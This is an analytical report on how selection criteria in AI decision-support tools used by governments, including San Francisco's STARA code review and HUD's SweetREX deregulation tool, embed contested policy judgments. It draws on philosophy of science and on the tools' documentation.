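# Contested policy judgments in the selection criteria of decision-support AI

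## How a decision-support tool arrives at its list

Governments hold more rules, contracts, grants and case files than their staff can read. San Francisco's municipal code and board resolutions alone run to about 16 million words. Public bodies have therefore begun to use software, increasingly built on large language models (AI systems that read and write text), to search this material for items to act on: regulations to delete, contracts to cancel, grants to end, people to investigate. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a paper on policymaking, describes the attraction of a model that can search more text than a team could read and give experts a first view to question.

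A decision-support tool sorts cases, scores them or flags them for action, and officials formally make the decision. Every such tool needs a selection criterion, which is the rule or description that determines which cases it flags. Many criteria rest on words such as "outdated", "burdensome" or "risky". Two people can agree on every fact about a regulation and still disagree about whether it is burdensome enough to delete. A criterion can therefore contain a policy stance, meaning a position on what ought to be done or given weight, even when officials present the resulting list as a technical finding. This is not in itself a fault, since governments are supposed to have policies. The important questions are who chose the criterion, with what authority, and whether the people it affects could see it.

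The examples in the table come from an invented city.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-support tool | Software that sorts, scores or flags cases for officials who formally make the decision | A program that goes through the city's permit rules and lists the outdated ones |
| Selection criterion | The rule or description by which the tool decides which cases to flag | "No amendment in the past 20 years" |
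| Prompt | The written instructions to a language model | "Read this rule and say whether it is outdated" |
| Target | The outcome that a predictive tool estimates | Whether a building will have a serious fire-safety fault within a year |
| Proxy | Something measurable that stands in for what the users care about | Faults that inspectors wrote down, standing in for faults that exist |
| Cut-off | The score at or above which the tool flags a case | A building that scores 70 out of 100 gets an inspection |
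| Default | What happens to a case if no reviewer objects | The rule goes into the repeal bill |
| Principal | The person or office on whose behalf and authority the tool runs | The mayor who ordered the clean-up |

### From the order to the repealed rule

Suppose a mayor orders the permit office to get rid of outdated permit rules. She has decided that permit rules are what to cut, and that being outdated is a good enough reason to cut one. Both decisions are hers to make because she won an election, but she has not said what "outdated" means.

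Before the office can use software to carry out her order, a deputy director and a data analyst have to turn it into a test that the software can apply to one rule at a time. Depending on which test they choose, a rule might count as outdated if it refers to an office or a technology that no longer exists, if the council has not amended it for 20 years, if nobody has applied it in the past five, or if it no longer serves a useful purpose. A 1974 rule that requires builders to file their plans in triplicate with carbon paper is outdated by any of these tests. A 1961 rule requires owners to notify the neighbours by post 30 days before demolishing a house, and owners still do so every week. That rule is outdated if the test is age, but not if the test is whether anyone still applies it. Whether it still serves a useful purpose is open to argument, since the answer depends on what one thinks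 neighbours are owed.

The analyst chooses the 20-year test because the amendment dates are already in the database. The deputy worries that this test will flag half the code and adds the condition that a rule must also be inconsistent with "modern permitting practice". Neither of them thinks of these choices as policy, and nobody has told the mayor about them.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with the data science team of a large American e-commerce company, where one of the two worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its manager asked for "better quality" leads. Staff first agreed that a good lead was a person whom a given dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their approval records, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about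 a tenth of its leads, and only as rough, overlapping ranges from different suppliers. Business analysts then said, based on earlier market analysis and some word of mouth, that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval. Staff had thus turned "quality" into "a credit score above 500" through three substitutions, each made because the data allowed it. The company halted the project when the model did little better than chance for scores near 500.

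Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the firm's other projects and concluded that staff negotiate such formulations and rarely weigh them in explicitly moral terms. They studied one company, and a public office has legal duties that a seller of leads does not. But the pressures that changed the definition (missing records, awkward formats, a convenient threshold) are hardly unique to car loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) repeats an argument from 2020 that formalizing a problem and building a predictive model already amounts to a policy intervention.

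The analyst in the permit office runs the tool, which gives a language model the prompt and each of 900 rules. For each rule, the model returns a yes or a no with a sentence of explanation. The analyst chose to give it no other information, such as records of how often neighbours respond to a demolition notice. The prompt doesn't define "modern permitting practice", so the model applies whatever sense of the phrase it acquired in training. It treats notice by post as old-fashioned, a judgment no one in the city has made, and the demolition rule is among the 212 rules it flags.

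A lawyer then reviews the list. The head of the office has given her three weeks and decided that flagged rules go into the repeal bill by default, unless she objects in writing. Under the opposite default, a rule she had no time to read would survive. She does not receive the 688 rules the model did not flag. Her task is to check whether the model read each rule correctly, so she confirms that the demolition rule dates from 1961 and requires a letter, then moves on to the next rule.

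Such arrangements are also design decisions. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, surveyed about 300 papers on how each stage of building a predictive tool affects fairness. For the deployment stage, they list where people are involved, how much discretion they have to depart from the tool's recommendation, and how they learn of it. The researchers also gave an exercise to 37 graduate students with some training in machine learning. The students often proposed human oversight as a remedy, but they did not work out what would follow from leaving the final decision to people.

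In the last step, the city council receives a single bill to repeal some 200 "outdated" rules, and passes it. Whoever drafted the bill chose to bundle the rules and call them "outdated". The council has the clearest authority of anyone in the chain to abolish the demolition notice, but it may not know that it has done so.

San Francisco did a similar exercise but made the policy judgment at a different point. The City Attorney's Office worked with Stanford University's RegLab, which had built a language-model system called STARA. According to *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025), STARA splits a legal code into units, attaches the headings, definitions and cross-references relevant to each, and has a language model classify the provisions and extract structured information. The partners used it to find every provision that requires the city to produce a report,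 which is close to a factual question, and it listed 528.

City lawyers and departments then decided which of these to drop. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's press release *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025), they chose requirements for reports that staff no longer produced, that the city could merge with others, or that no longer served "a useful policy function or purpose". Of the 488 requirements that the city could amend in this way, the bill proposed to delete 140 and modify 34.

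The disputable criterion never entered the model, but it remained part of the lawyers' consultation with the offices that had to write the reports. People who read the reports had no comparable role at that stage. Keeping the contested word out of the prompt makes a tool easier to check, but it does not settle who should apply that word or how.

### Where the criterion sits

The car-loan model and the permit tool are different kinds of software, and an examiner has to look for the criterion in different places.

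The builders of a predictive tool choose a target, assemble records of past cases in which the outcome is known, and fit a model that scores each new case. Officials then act on cases at or above a cut-off. The target and the cut-off together form the criterion, such as "buildings with at least a 70 in 100 chance of a serious fault within a year". The target is usually harder to judge, because what officials care about rarely appears in a database. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, gives the example of a tool meant to find children "at risk" by estimating whether a child will enter care within six months of a visit from child protective services. Whether entering care is a reasonable stand-in for being at risk is a question about children and the care system, and statisticians have no special standing to answer it.

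*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) notes that it is often unclear which target would help decision makers reach their goals. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a paper based on child welfare, explains that in public services even a successful outcome is hard to define, because a person's life can stabilize and become unstable again several times.

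Even people with training lose track of the step from goal to target. In the exercise that Black and colleagues ran, some members of a team working on organ transplants described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, while others described it as predicting who would receive one at a given hospital. A model trained on past decisions can only make that prediction. If the hospital then uses the scores to allocate organs, it has adopted its past practice as its criterion, perhaps without anyone having defended that practice.

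The cut-off determines how many people could face action because of the tool and how strong the grounds must be, even though it looks like a technical setting. Risk scores used to investigate people raise the same issue, with higher stakes.

A language model that follows written instructions needs no target and no local records. The criterion is written in the prompt in ordinary words, as in the tool for deleting regulations at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Anyone examining the tool can read the prompt in a few minutes without knowing any statistics. But a prompt can look complete and still leave the decisive term undefined, as with "modern permitting practice". A language model can act on a word like "outdated" without anyone specifying what it means, whereas someone building a predictive tool has to pick a column of data to stand for "risk", which leaves a record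 of the choice.

Some tools combine a prompt with a numerical cut-off. For example, an office may ask a language model to rate each rule's burden from 1 to 10, then flag every rule rated 7 or above. The prompt and the cut-off together make up the selection criterion, so anyone who reads only one of them will miss part of it.

### Error, uneven treatment and a disputed criterion

People who object to such a tool may mean quite different things, and the remedy for one complaint can be useless against another.

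The tool may apply its criterion wrongly. For example, it might flag a permit rule as referring to an abolished harbour board when the board still exists under a new name. Anyone with the right documents can confirm such an error, and better software or more careful checking will make these errors less common.

The tool may also apply its criterion unevenly between groups. For example, it might wrongly flag rules that protect street vendors twice as often as equally old rules that protect shopkeepers. A similar problem arises when developers use arrests as a proxy for crime, as they often do. Passi and Barocas point out that arrests are a racially biased record of who commits crime. They add that the usual tests will not reveal this bias, because the test data have the same bias as the training data. A large technical literature covers how to measure and correct such disparities.

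People may also object to a tool's instructions even when it follows them accurately and evenly, and this report is about objections of that kind. Passi and Barocas describe a practice in American college admissions called "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. It can then split one poor student's $20,000 scholarship into four smaller awards for wealthier students, who will pay the rest of the fees. A more accurate model would not satisfy a critic who thinks that aid should go to those who need it, because the critic wants the university to ask a different question.

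Complaints about uneven treatment and about the choice of target overlap in practice. Black and colleagues cite a health-care tool that was meant to find the sickest patients but estimated their costs instead, which added to racial disparities in who received extra care. A disparity is therefore a reason to examine the criterion, but its absence is little evidence that the criterion is acceptable, since a tool can treat every group alike and still pursue an aim that half the city rejects.

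The argument in San Francisco was largely about the criterion and how the city had applied it. The city had removed its last newspaper racks by 2025, and no one seems to have defended the biennial report on them. But Mission Local (2026) reported that when the bill reached the Board of Supervisors in June 2026, Supervisor Myrna Melgar asked whether the city still needed to track equal pay for women, a question that searching the code could not answer. The board postponed the vote for two weeks, and amendments restored reports on domestic violence and sexual harassment, among others. The bill still cut the audit of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years, which Supervisor Jackie Fielder opposed on civil-liberties grounds, according to Mission Local (2026). It passed seven to four. Melgar agreed with the substance of the changes but voted no because she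 considered the process insufficient for the "policy decisions" involved in dropping reports.

In San Francisco Public Press' *In City Hall, Is Paperwork a Burden or a Boon for Engagement?* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Rafael Mandelman, replies that making such calls is the job of elected officials. He was right about authority, because an elected majority adopted the bill in public. It is less clear whether people could see what the majority was adopting. The board's clerk found that the official summary left out some of the changes, and Melgar had to run the 362 pages through Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to understand what they did.

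## Telling a policy stance from a technical choice

Most of the dozens of choices that developers make when building a tool are not policy. To sort them, an examiner can ask whether two competent people who agreed on every relevant fact could still disagree about a criterion because they want different outcomes. If so, the criterion contains a policy stance. The choice is technical if a document or measurement would settle the disagreement.

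The test includes the condition that people want different things so that it excludes disputes over vague language. Two inspectors may argue about whether a three-walled shed is a "building" without caring which answer prevails, and any sensible definition will settle their argument.

People rarely agree on every fact, so the examiner has to approximate, for example by asking each side what evidence would change its mind. In the invented permit office, an official who wants to delete the 1961 demolition notice, but would keep it if records showed that neighbours respond to it, is mostly making a factual claim. If the official would delete it whatever the records showed, that is a position on what owners owe their neighbours.

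### Three meanings of "outdated"

An examiner should apply the test first to whether a rule meets the criterion, and then to whether meeting the criterion is a good reason to delete the rule.

Suppose a rule counts as "outdated" if it cites a repealed statute. Anyone can look up the statute, so competent people will not disagree for long about whether a rule meets this criterion. They may well disagree about what to do next. If a rule on fire exits cites a state housing act that the legislature has since replaced, flagging the rule for correction involves hardly any policy judgment, but flagging it for deletion treats a clerical defect as a reason to drop the fire exit requirement.

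"Outdated" may instead mean that the conditions the rule addressed are gone. Sometimes this is nearly as easy to check. For example, Mission Local reported that San Francisco's code still referred to library fines after the library had stopped charging late fees. The demolition notice is harder to judge. Suppose the council of 1961 wanted both to warn neighbours about dust and to give them a chance to object, and that water sprays now deal with most of the dust. Whether the conditions are gone depends on which purpose matters more, and people who know the rule's whole history can still disagree about that.

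Finally, officials may call a rule outdated because current leaders no longer want it. A tool could apply this criterion very accurately, since one can ask the mayor whether he or she wants the rule. But the criterion is purely a policy stance. The rule and its surroundings may not have changed, and the next mayor may want it back. Officials who call such a rule outdated present their own preference as a property of the rule.

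Wide agreement can make a policy stance hard to notice. In their brief on San Francisco, Surani and colleagues illustrate "outdated or illegal provisions" with a rule that anyone under 21 needs a parent's written consent to get a library card. Hardly anyone would defend that rule today, partly because 21 is no longer the age of majority and partly because views have changed about what young adults should be free to do.

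### Words that describe and evaluate at once

"Outdated" is hard to pin down partly because calling a rule outdated both describes it and gives a reason to drop it. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called ethical words like this thick concepts, with examples including "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude". They are "world-guided", meaning that people can apply them rightly or wrongly depending on the facts. They are also "action-guiding", because when one applies, someone often has a reason to act, though other reasons may outweigh it. "Outdated" carries much less moral weight than "brutality", but it is also both world-guided and action-guiding.

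Williams saw no reason to assume that such a word always has a purely descriptive equivalent, one that leaves out the disapproval and could be given to software. He argued that people extend a word to new cases according to the interest it serves, so an observer has to understand that interest, though not share it, to predict where they will apply the word next.

A language model given only the word "outdated" is in a roughly similar position, since the people who wrote its training text may have had different interests from the city's. The permit office could avoid this by replacing the word with "no amendment in the past 20 years", which software can apply exactly. But the tool would then find old rules and miss a three-year-old rule about a technology that has already disappeared.

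In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Anna Alexandrova calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment, whether moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for a person). One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Researchers can test this only after deciding whether well-being consists of pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or functioning well. That decision can change the result. Alexandrova cites a 2010 article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which found that high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not their emotional well-being.

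"Outdated rules slow down building permits" is also a mixed claim. Even if a city measured the delays precisely, the finding would still depend on which rules it called outdated.

### Can any criterion be neutral?

These ideas support an argument that no criterion for "outdated" can be neutral:

1. Software cannot act on the word until someone defines it or leaves a model to supply a meaning.
2. Several definitions are available, and they flag different rules.
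3. The facts about the rules do not determine which definition is right. The word is there to pick out rules that the city has reason to drop, so choosing a definition means deciding what counts as such a reason.
4. People who agree on the facts can disagree about what counts as such a reason.
5. Therefore, any criterion for "outdated" rests on a policy stance.

The same steps work for "burdensome". An office can count the hours a rule takes to follow, but calling the rule burdensome adds the judgment that it is not worth those hours.

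The most disputable premise is that the facts cannot determine the definition. One reply is that the law sometimes determines it, for instance when a statute requires an agency to remove every form that nobody has filed for ten years. The agency's staff then have no choice to make. But the definition still reflects a policy stance, which the legislature took and had more authority to take than the staff.

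The conclusion concerns the criterion and leaves open how much any particular result depends on it. The permit rule about carbon paper, for example, is outdated on every definition the office considered, so the office doesn't need to choose between definitions to judge rules like that one. Alexandrova similarly says that measures that hold up under all the main conceptions of well-being gain objectivity "on the cheap".

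In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961), Ernest Nagel replied to critics who held that fact and value are inseparable in the study of human affairs. He thought they had confused two kinds of judgment. A physiologist who decides that an animal is anemic compares its red blood cell count with a standard. Nagel called this a characterizing judgment, an estimate of how far something fits a more or less clearly defined type. If the physiologist adds that anemia is undesirable, that is an appraising judgment, which expresses approval or disapproval. The physiologist can find that an animal is anemic without disapproving of the condition. The "normal" count is somewhat vague because it varies with age and altitude, so the finding takes some judgment, but that judgment need not involve any view about what is good for animals.

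By Nagel's distinction, applying a criterion can be a technical matter. Once the permit office has defined "outdated" as unamended for 20 years, analysts who support the demolition notice and analysts who oppose it will get the same answer from the amendment dates. The list is therefore not purely political, because anyone can verify that part of it. The office can count the tool's errors and have a lawyer check them. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argued, however, that deciding how many errors to accept is a further value judgment.

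The distinction does not make the choice of definition purely technical. Alexandrova restates Nagel's approach as a series of conditional claims, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, then it is caused by...". Researchers can investigate these claims without endorsing the "if", but someone still has to decide which ones to investigate. In her view, Nagel's approach only moves the value judgment to a less appropriate stage. Researchers could adopt whatever definition the community uses, but communities disagree among themselves. They could try every definition, but there are too many, and picking a few requires judging which are plausible.

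Alexandrova also rejects the idea that researchers should stick to the facts and leave the definition to philosophers or democratic decision makers. She argues that value questions come up throughout the research, and that people who study the facts closely often learn something about values from them.

The division of labour is more attractive for a public office than for a laboratory, because a city has people with the authority to choose. But the objections to it still have force. After the mayor approves the 20-year test, the analyst has to decide whether renumbering a rule counts as amending it and what to do when a date is missing. Either decision could move dozens of rules on or off the list. A clerk who has answered neighbours' letters for years may also know better than the mayor how much the demolition notice matters. The arrangement works only if staff bring such questions, and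 what they know about them, back to the mayor.

Nagel conceded that people who use words such as "mercenary" or "cruel" normally express disapproval as well as describing something. "Outdated" has the same effect in the heading of a list. The analyst found only that certain rules had not been amended in 20 years, but a council member who reads "outdated rules" will take the list as advice to repeal them. The heading "Rules not amended in 20 years" would avoid most of this problem without losing any information.

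### What an elected government may build in

A mayor might accept all of this and see no problem, because she won the election, her voters wanted fewer rules, and the tool reflects her priorities. If she did not shape it, the tool would reflect the priorities of a deputy director and a data analyst, whom nobody elected.

This objection is largely right, and it would be wrong to demand that officials remove policy from their tools. But her authority covers only the choices she made or knowingly left to others, and her staff settled on 20 years and "modern permitting practice" without telling her. Even a choice she made would be subject to the legal limits on what a new government can undo.

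Elected officials may also disagree with a criterion. In San Francisco, Supervisor Shamann Walton complained that the City Attorney, the departments and the supervisors had all weighed in on the reporting bill, "everyone but the public", San Francisco Public Press reported. A majority can outvote such a complaint, as it did here, but voters can hold the majority to account only if they can tell what it chose.

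An election also does not entitle officials to claim that a search produced a conclusion they had already reached. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, argues that political values may legitimately guide research, but not when they drive the inquiry to a predetermined conclusion. By that standard, a mayor may tell her staff to look for rules that delay new housing, but the staff may not keep rewording the prompt until the AI flags the rules she had already named, because the result would then only appear to be evidence.

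### Three ways to hide a stance

Selection criteria can reflect a policy stance openly. The stance is hidden if the people who chose it kept it to themselves, described it as technical, or never noticed it.

An undisclosed stance is the easiest to understand. Suppose an aide to the mayor adds a line to the prompt that makes the model more likely to flag rules that tenants' groups campaigned for, and the office does not release the prompt. Publishing the prompt would immediately reveal the stance.

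Publishing a criterion does much less to open it to challenge when officials have described the stance behind it as technical. Even if the criterion is on the city's website, few people will think to argue with it if the mayor calls the exercise housekeeping. Alexandrova advises researchers to acknowledge that other definitions exist, and that the disagreement about them is partly about values and not only about which measure is more convenient. An office could do the same in a paragraph by saying which definitions of "outdated" it rejected and why.

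People cannot disclose a stance they have not noticed. Alexandrova calls this danger "inattention" and recalls a UK Treasury economist who told a colleague in government, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" The economist apparently saw no choice to defend. Nagel thought it helpful for researchers to state their value assumptions, but he considered this close to "a counsel of perfection" because people are unaware of many of them. He put more trust in criticism from people with different commitments. For the permit office, this would mean showing the criterion to people who stand to lose from it, such as the neighbours of a house due for demolition.

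How a stance came to be hidden matters for assigning blame, but it makes no difference to the neighbour who never gets the letter. Disclosure doesn't solve every problem either, since a city can publish a criterion that the people affected have good reason to reject. Alexandrova calls this "imposition" and recommends consulting those people before settling the definition. She cites the UK's Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 whether its proposed measures of well-being were complete.

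### The question San Francisco gave to the machine

According to Apolitical's *STARA*, a San Francisco department asked the City Attorney's Office which of the department's reporting rules were outdated or duplicated. The office widened the request to the whole city government. As the city and the Stanford lab both describe it, the office used STARA only to find required reports, and people made the contested judgment about which rules were outdated or duplicated. Mission Local, by contrast, attributed that judgment to the AI when it wrote that the partners used AI "to identify redundancies".

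*What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) explains how STARA searches a legal code. A user describes which provisions count as relevant and can add examples. A language model helps turn the description into detailed criteria, and a keyword filter narrows the code to several thousand candidates. A model then compares each candidate with the criteria and returns a yes or no with its reasoning. In an earlier search for the city's commissions, officials supplied a long definition that covered permanent and temporary boards, task forces and working groups but excluded the Board of Supervisors.

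Once officials have fixed such a definition, the tool's answers are characterizing judgments in Nagel's sense, and researchers can test them. Surani and colleagues checked 50 random results from each search by hand. For the commissions, 94% of the checked results fitted the definition, and the search found all 111 commissions already on record and 33 more. For reports that federal law requires agencies to send to Congress, 96% were correct, and the search found 99.5% of the known provisions. Accuracy may differ for San Francisco's own list of reports. The researchers add that some searches are harder to define, and that the people labeling the results may disagree. A search for reports that are "no longer useful" would be one of these. If the checkers disagreed about what makes a report useful, checking 50 results would not show whether the model was right.

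The choice of what to search for, made before any of this, already reflected a policy stance. The lab's brief describes required reports as a drain on civil servants' time, and the partners chose them from several possible first targets. A group worried about official secrecy might have searched the same code for programmes that do not have to report to anyone.

The table applies the test to the questions that came up in the project. The grounds for cutting reports come from the San Francisco City Attorney.

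| Question | Who answered it | What evidence bears on it | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this provision require a report? | STARA | The text of the code | Little, once someone has defined "report" |
| Do staff still produce it? | City lawyers and departments | Departments' records | Whether to drop a neglected report or start writing it again |
| Could another report cover it? | City lawyers and departments | The contents of both reports | Whether readers would lose something they need |
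| Is it due too often for the workload? | City lawyers and departments | Staff hours | How much time the oversight is worth |
| Does it still serve a useful policy purpose? | City lawyers and departments | Who uses it, and for what | Which uses count |

Deleting a reporting requirement because staff no longer produce the report is a policy choice, even though whether they produce it is a factual question. Rafael Mandelman, the bill's sponsor, pointed out that staff who skip a required report are technically violating the code, according to Mission Local. Either deleting the requirement or writing the report would end the violation. The same choice arises in federal law. Surani and colleagues identified 1,119 reports that a 2022 act requires agencies to make public, and found only 42 of them in the government's online repository. They see a promising area for statutory reform, but someone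 who accepts the same numbers could call for enforcement instead.

The reasons for keeping reports also involved policy. The city left 64% of the amendable requirements unchanged, in some cases because the board had enacted them recently. This is a milder version of the permit office's age test, and it is defensible because a recent vote is some evidence of what the current board wants.

The city was open about its stance. The City Attorney published the grounds in June 2025, more than a year before the vote. The bill's title, given in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026), was less helpful. It describes the bill as removing "Obsolete Programs and Requirements" and carrying out "Other Code Cleanup", then lists 113 numbered subjects on which the bill would change reporting. The newspaper-rack zones and the surveillance audits appear in the same list, and nothing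 marks the first change as tidying up or the second as a decision about oversight.

The list also included the equal-pay reports that Supervisor Myrna Melgar had asked about. This was a plain error, since an earlier ordinance had already removed the requirement, and the board struck the reports from the bill on 14 July 2026 for that reason. Checking the current code was enough to correct it. Supervisors who think the city should still collect those figures would now have to pass a new requirement.

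## Reading the instructions: the HUD tool for deleting regulations

In San Francisco, software found the required reports and people decided which to drop. In 2025 HUD, the US housing department, left much more of the judgment to software when it tried SweetREX, a language-model tool that recommends regulations for deletion. A team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk led until May of that year, brought the tool to HUD. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* (2026), its name comes from a DOGE associate, Christopher Sweet.

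Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit, obtained some of the tool's documents through freedom-of-information requests. The most complete is *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2025), a guide for the HUD staff who reviewed the recommendations, released with slides. Scott Langmack (2025), a member of the DOGE team, had circulated an earlier version of the instructions by email in May. The instructions are good practice material for an examiner because they state some policy openly and include some in the layout of a spreadsheet.

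The public has only a summary of nine criteria, which comes to fewer than 200 words. One slide advertises more than 8,000 words of "prompt engineering", but HUD withheld its prompts as part of internal deliberation, as Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation reported in July 2026.

### From statute to draft rule

SweetREX works through regulations one section at a time. It fetches the statutes that each section cites as its authority and gives them to a language model. The model answers YES or NO to whether the section is "statutorily required" and explains its answer. It may also mark single clauses for deletion in a section it would keep. The guide's example is a federal rule on sugar marketing, in which a penalty on processors who knowingly sell more than their allocation is bracketed for removal.

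The answers go into a spreadsheet with one row per section. Policy staff respond to each with AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE. They use EXCLUDE for sections that should stay out of the exercise, for instance because another rulemaking already deals with them. The software ignores changes outside the yellow columns, and none of those columns is for objections to the criteria themselves.

When the lawyers upload the finished spreadsheet, the software drafts a marked-up regulation and two alternative legal notices. One is a notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites public comment before anything changes. The other is a direct final rule, a faster procedure for changes that officials expect nobody to contest. Staff recommend which to use, so they have to predict who would object. The designers also planned for the software to group the public's comments by argument. Staff would then select the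 arguments they thought belonged in the final rule, and the software would draft that rule within minutes.

### "Required" and "authorized"

DOGE presented the tool as a way to enforce Executive Order 14219, which President Trump signed in February 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Lawful Governance and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Deregulatory Initiative* (2025), required agency heads to identify seven classes of regulation. Four classes are defined by legal problems, such as departing from the best reading of the statute. The other three are defined by effects: costs to private parties, harm to the national interest, and burdens on business.

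The order has no class for rules that no statute requires. Its legal classes depend on whether Congress allowed a rule, while the first column of the spreadsheet is about whether Congress required it. The difference is large because Congress often authorizes a department to make rules and lets it decide which ones to make.

Suppose a statute lets a housing department set safety standards for the homes it subsidises, and the department requires smoke alarms, which the statute doesn't itself require. If the alarms are cheap and save lives, the rule probably falls into none of the order's seven classes. But the literal answer to "statutorily required" is NO, and in the spreadsheet, NO means a recommendation to delete. The 8,000-word prompt might define "required" more broadly, but a reviewer who has only the instructions cannot tell whether it does.

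The finding that the statute does not require smoke alarms is mostly legal under the test for a policy stance, because two lawyers could agree on it while disagreeing about whether smoke alarms are worth having. The policy stance comes in the next step, which treats the absence of a legal duty as a reason to delete the regulation.

DOGE's instructions partly allow for this, since staff may keep a section that is "necessary for another reason". But they must then select DISAGREE, even if they think the legal finding is correct, because selecting AGREE means accepting both the finding and the deletion. Separate columns for the two questions would have shown how often staff accepted the finding but rejected the deletion.

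The tool's purpose may also have widened. In an April 2025 email quoted by Hannah Natanson and colleagues (2025) in the Washington Post, HUD told staff that AI would look for discrepancies between public-housing regulations and the underlying statute. By late May, the instructions Langmack sent round also covered unnecessary burdens, the national interest and race.

### The nine criteria

DOGE said its nine criteria were for "determining compliance" and came from the executive order and *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. In that 2024 decision, the Supreme Court told courts to use their own judgment about what a statute allows, and not to defer to an agency merely because the statute is ambiguous. The instructions do not explain how the software reaches a single YES or NO from the nine criteria.

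| | The criterion flags a section that... | Type | Compared with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lacks a clear basis in the best reading of its statute | Contested legal reading | Adds the word "clear" |
| 2 | raises serious constitutional concerns or potentially exceeds federal power | Contested legal reading | Adds "potentially" |
| 3 | rests on an unlawful delegation of legislative power | Contested legal reading | Adds that the section makes "fundamental policy decisions" Congress did not specify |
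| 4 | addresses major social, political or economic issues without clear authorization | Contested legal reading | Narrower: the order covers matters "of significance", not only major ones |
| 5 | imposes significant private costs that appear to outweigh public benefits | Policy judgment | The order covers costs "not outweighed" by benefits, so a tie counts against the rule |
| 6 | harms national interests by unjustifiably impeding areas like innovation | Policy judgment | Drops "significantly" and replaces a list of nine areas with two examples |
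| 7 | puts undue burdens on small businesses or private enterprises | Policy judgment | The order has "and" where the tool has "or" |
| 8 | only restates the statute | Close to clerical | Not in the order |
| 9 | uses racial classifications or treats people differently by race, whatever the intent | Part text search, part policy judgment | Not in the order |

The first four are legal questions, but nobody can look up the answers the way they could check whether a statute still exists. Competent lawyers disagree about them, sometimes because the text is hard to interpret and sometimes because they differ over how much power agencies ought to have. A NO in a spreadsheet cell looks as settled as a case decided with a court's authority, even though no court has ruled.

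A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that it was "infeasible" for a language model to reach reasoned judgments under a decision as recent and open-ended as *Loper Bright*. That may underrate current models, and the former employee offered no test of the claim. Even with a better model, good lawyers would still read some statutes in two ways, and the model would be more useful if it reported both readings. An examiner could give a sample of flagged sections to lawyers with different views of agency power and count how often they disagree.

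Criteria 5 to 7 are policy judgments, and DOGE labelled them as such by including the words "high-level policy consideration" or "high-level policy judgment" in each. This was more candid than presenting them as "housekeeping". Two officials could agree on what a repair standard costs landlords and what it does for tenants, and still disagree about whether it is worth the money.

But the label leaves out whose policy consideration it is. The president had not specified how to weigh landlords' costs against tenants' safety, so the model had to supply a weighting. A slide on the model's inputs lists only statutes and related authority documents, with nothing on what a section costs or whom it protects. According to another slide, the draft documents would include a "basic economic impact", and a more complex one would follow about a month later. If the input slide is complete, the model was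 relying on general impressions from its training whenever it flagged a section under criterion 5.

The spreadsheet has fields for "non compliant" text, and a clause can end up there because it seems expensive, even if it breaks no law. A lawyer with a long list to get through will probably read the label as a legal finding.

Criterion 8 is the closest to a technical check, since anyone can compare the regulation with the statute. But whether to delete a duplicate is still a small policy question, because the repetition is useful to some readers, such as a landlord with two flats who may read the regulation but never the United States Code.

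Criterion 9 involves a contested policy judgment, though it looks just as mechanical and a search for the word "race" would find many of the sections. Suppose a rule tells lenders to record applicants' race so that officials can detect discrimination. People who agree on exactly what that rule does will disagree about whether it belongs with rules that exclude people by race. The criterion groups them together because it applies "regardless of intent." This criterion and the one on redundancy may have a basis elsewhere in the administration's policy, but the instructions cite none, and neither criterion follows from a decision about how courts read statutes.

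The smaller wording changes also affect the length of the list. Read literally, the order's seventh class covers only rules that both burden small business and impede private enterprise. With "or" in place of "and", a rule that burdens only large property companies qualifies. Some of the changes narrowed the criteria, as the table shows, so the rewording does not look like a consistent effort to flag more rules.

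DOGE's documents also word the third criterion differently. In the staff instructions, it covers a section that "is based on" an unlawful delegation, while on a slide it covers one that "appears" to be. A model told to flag sections that appear to meet the criterion will flag more than a model told to flag only those that do, so the examiner has to find out which version the model received.

### What the review form adds

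A good part of the policy is in the instructions and the form, not the criteria. The instructions describe the proposed eliminations to reviewers as "the default case", and several features of the form reinforce that default.

Under the instructions, staff who want to keep a section that the tool has flagged for deletion should write about three or four sentences, ideally explaining why its subject is "essential" to the department's core mission, its statutory obligations or the integrity of a program. To delete a section that the tool would keep, they should write about one sentence. If they agree with a proposed deletion, they need not give a reason, and the substantive review of that section ends. If they keep a flagged section, they then consider which of its clauses could be cut.

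An official with an afternoon to deal with 40 flagged sections could accept every deletion by making 40 menu selections, while keeping all 40 would require writing 120 to 160 sentences, followed by a clause-by-clause review. The official may well think a section is useful without being able to call it "essential", and the form has no obvious place to record that judgment.

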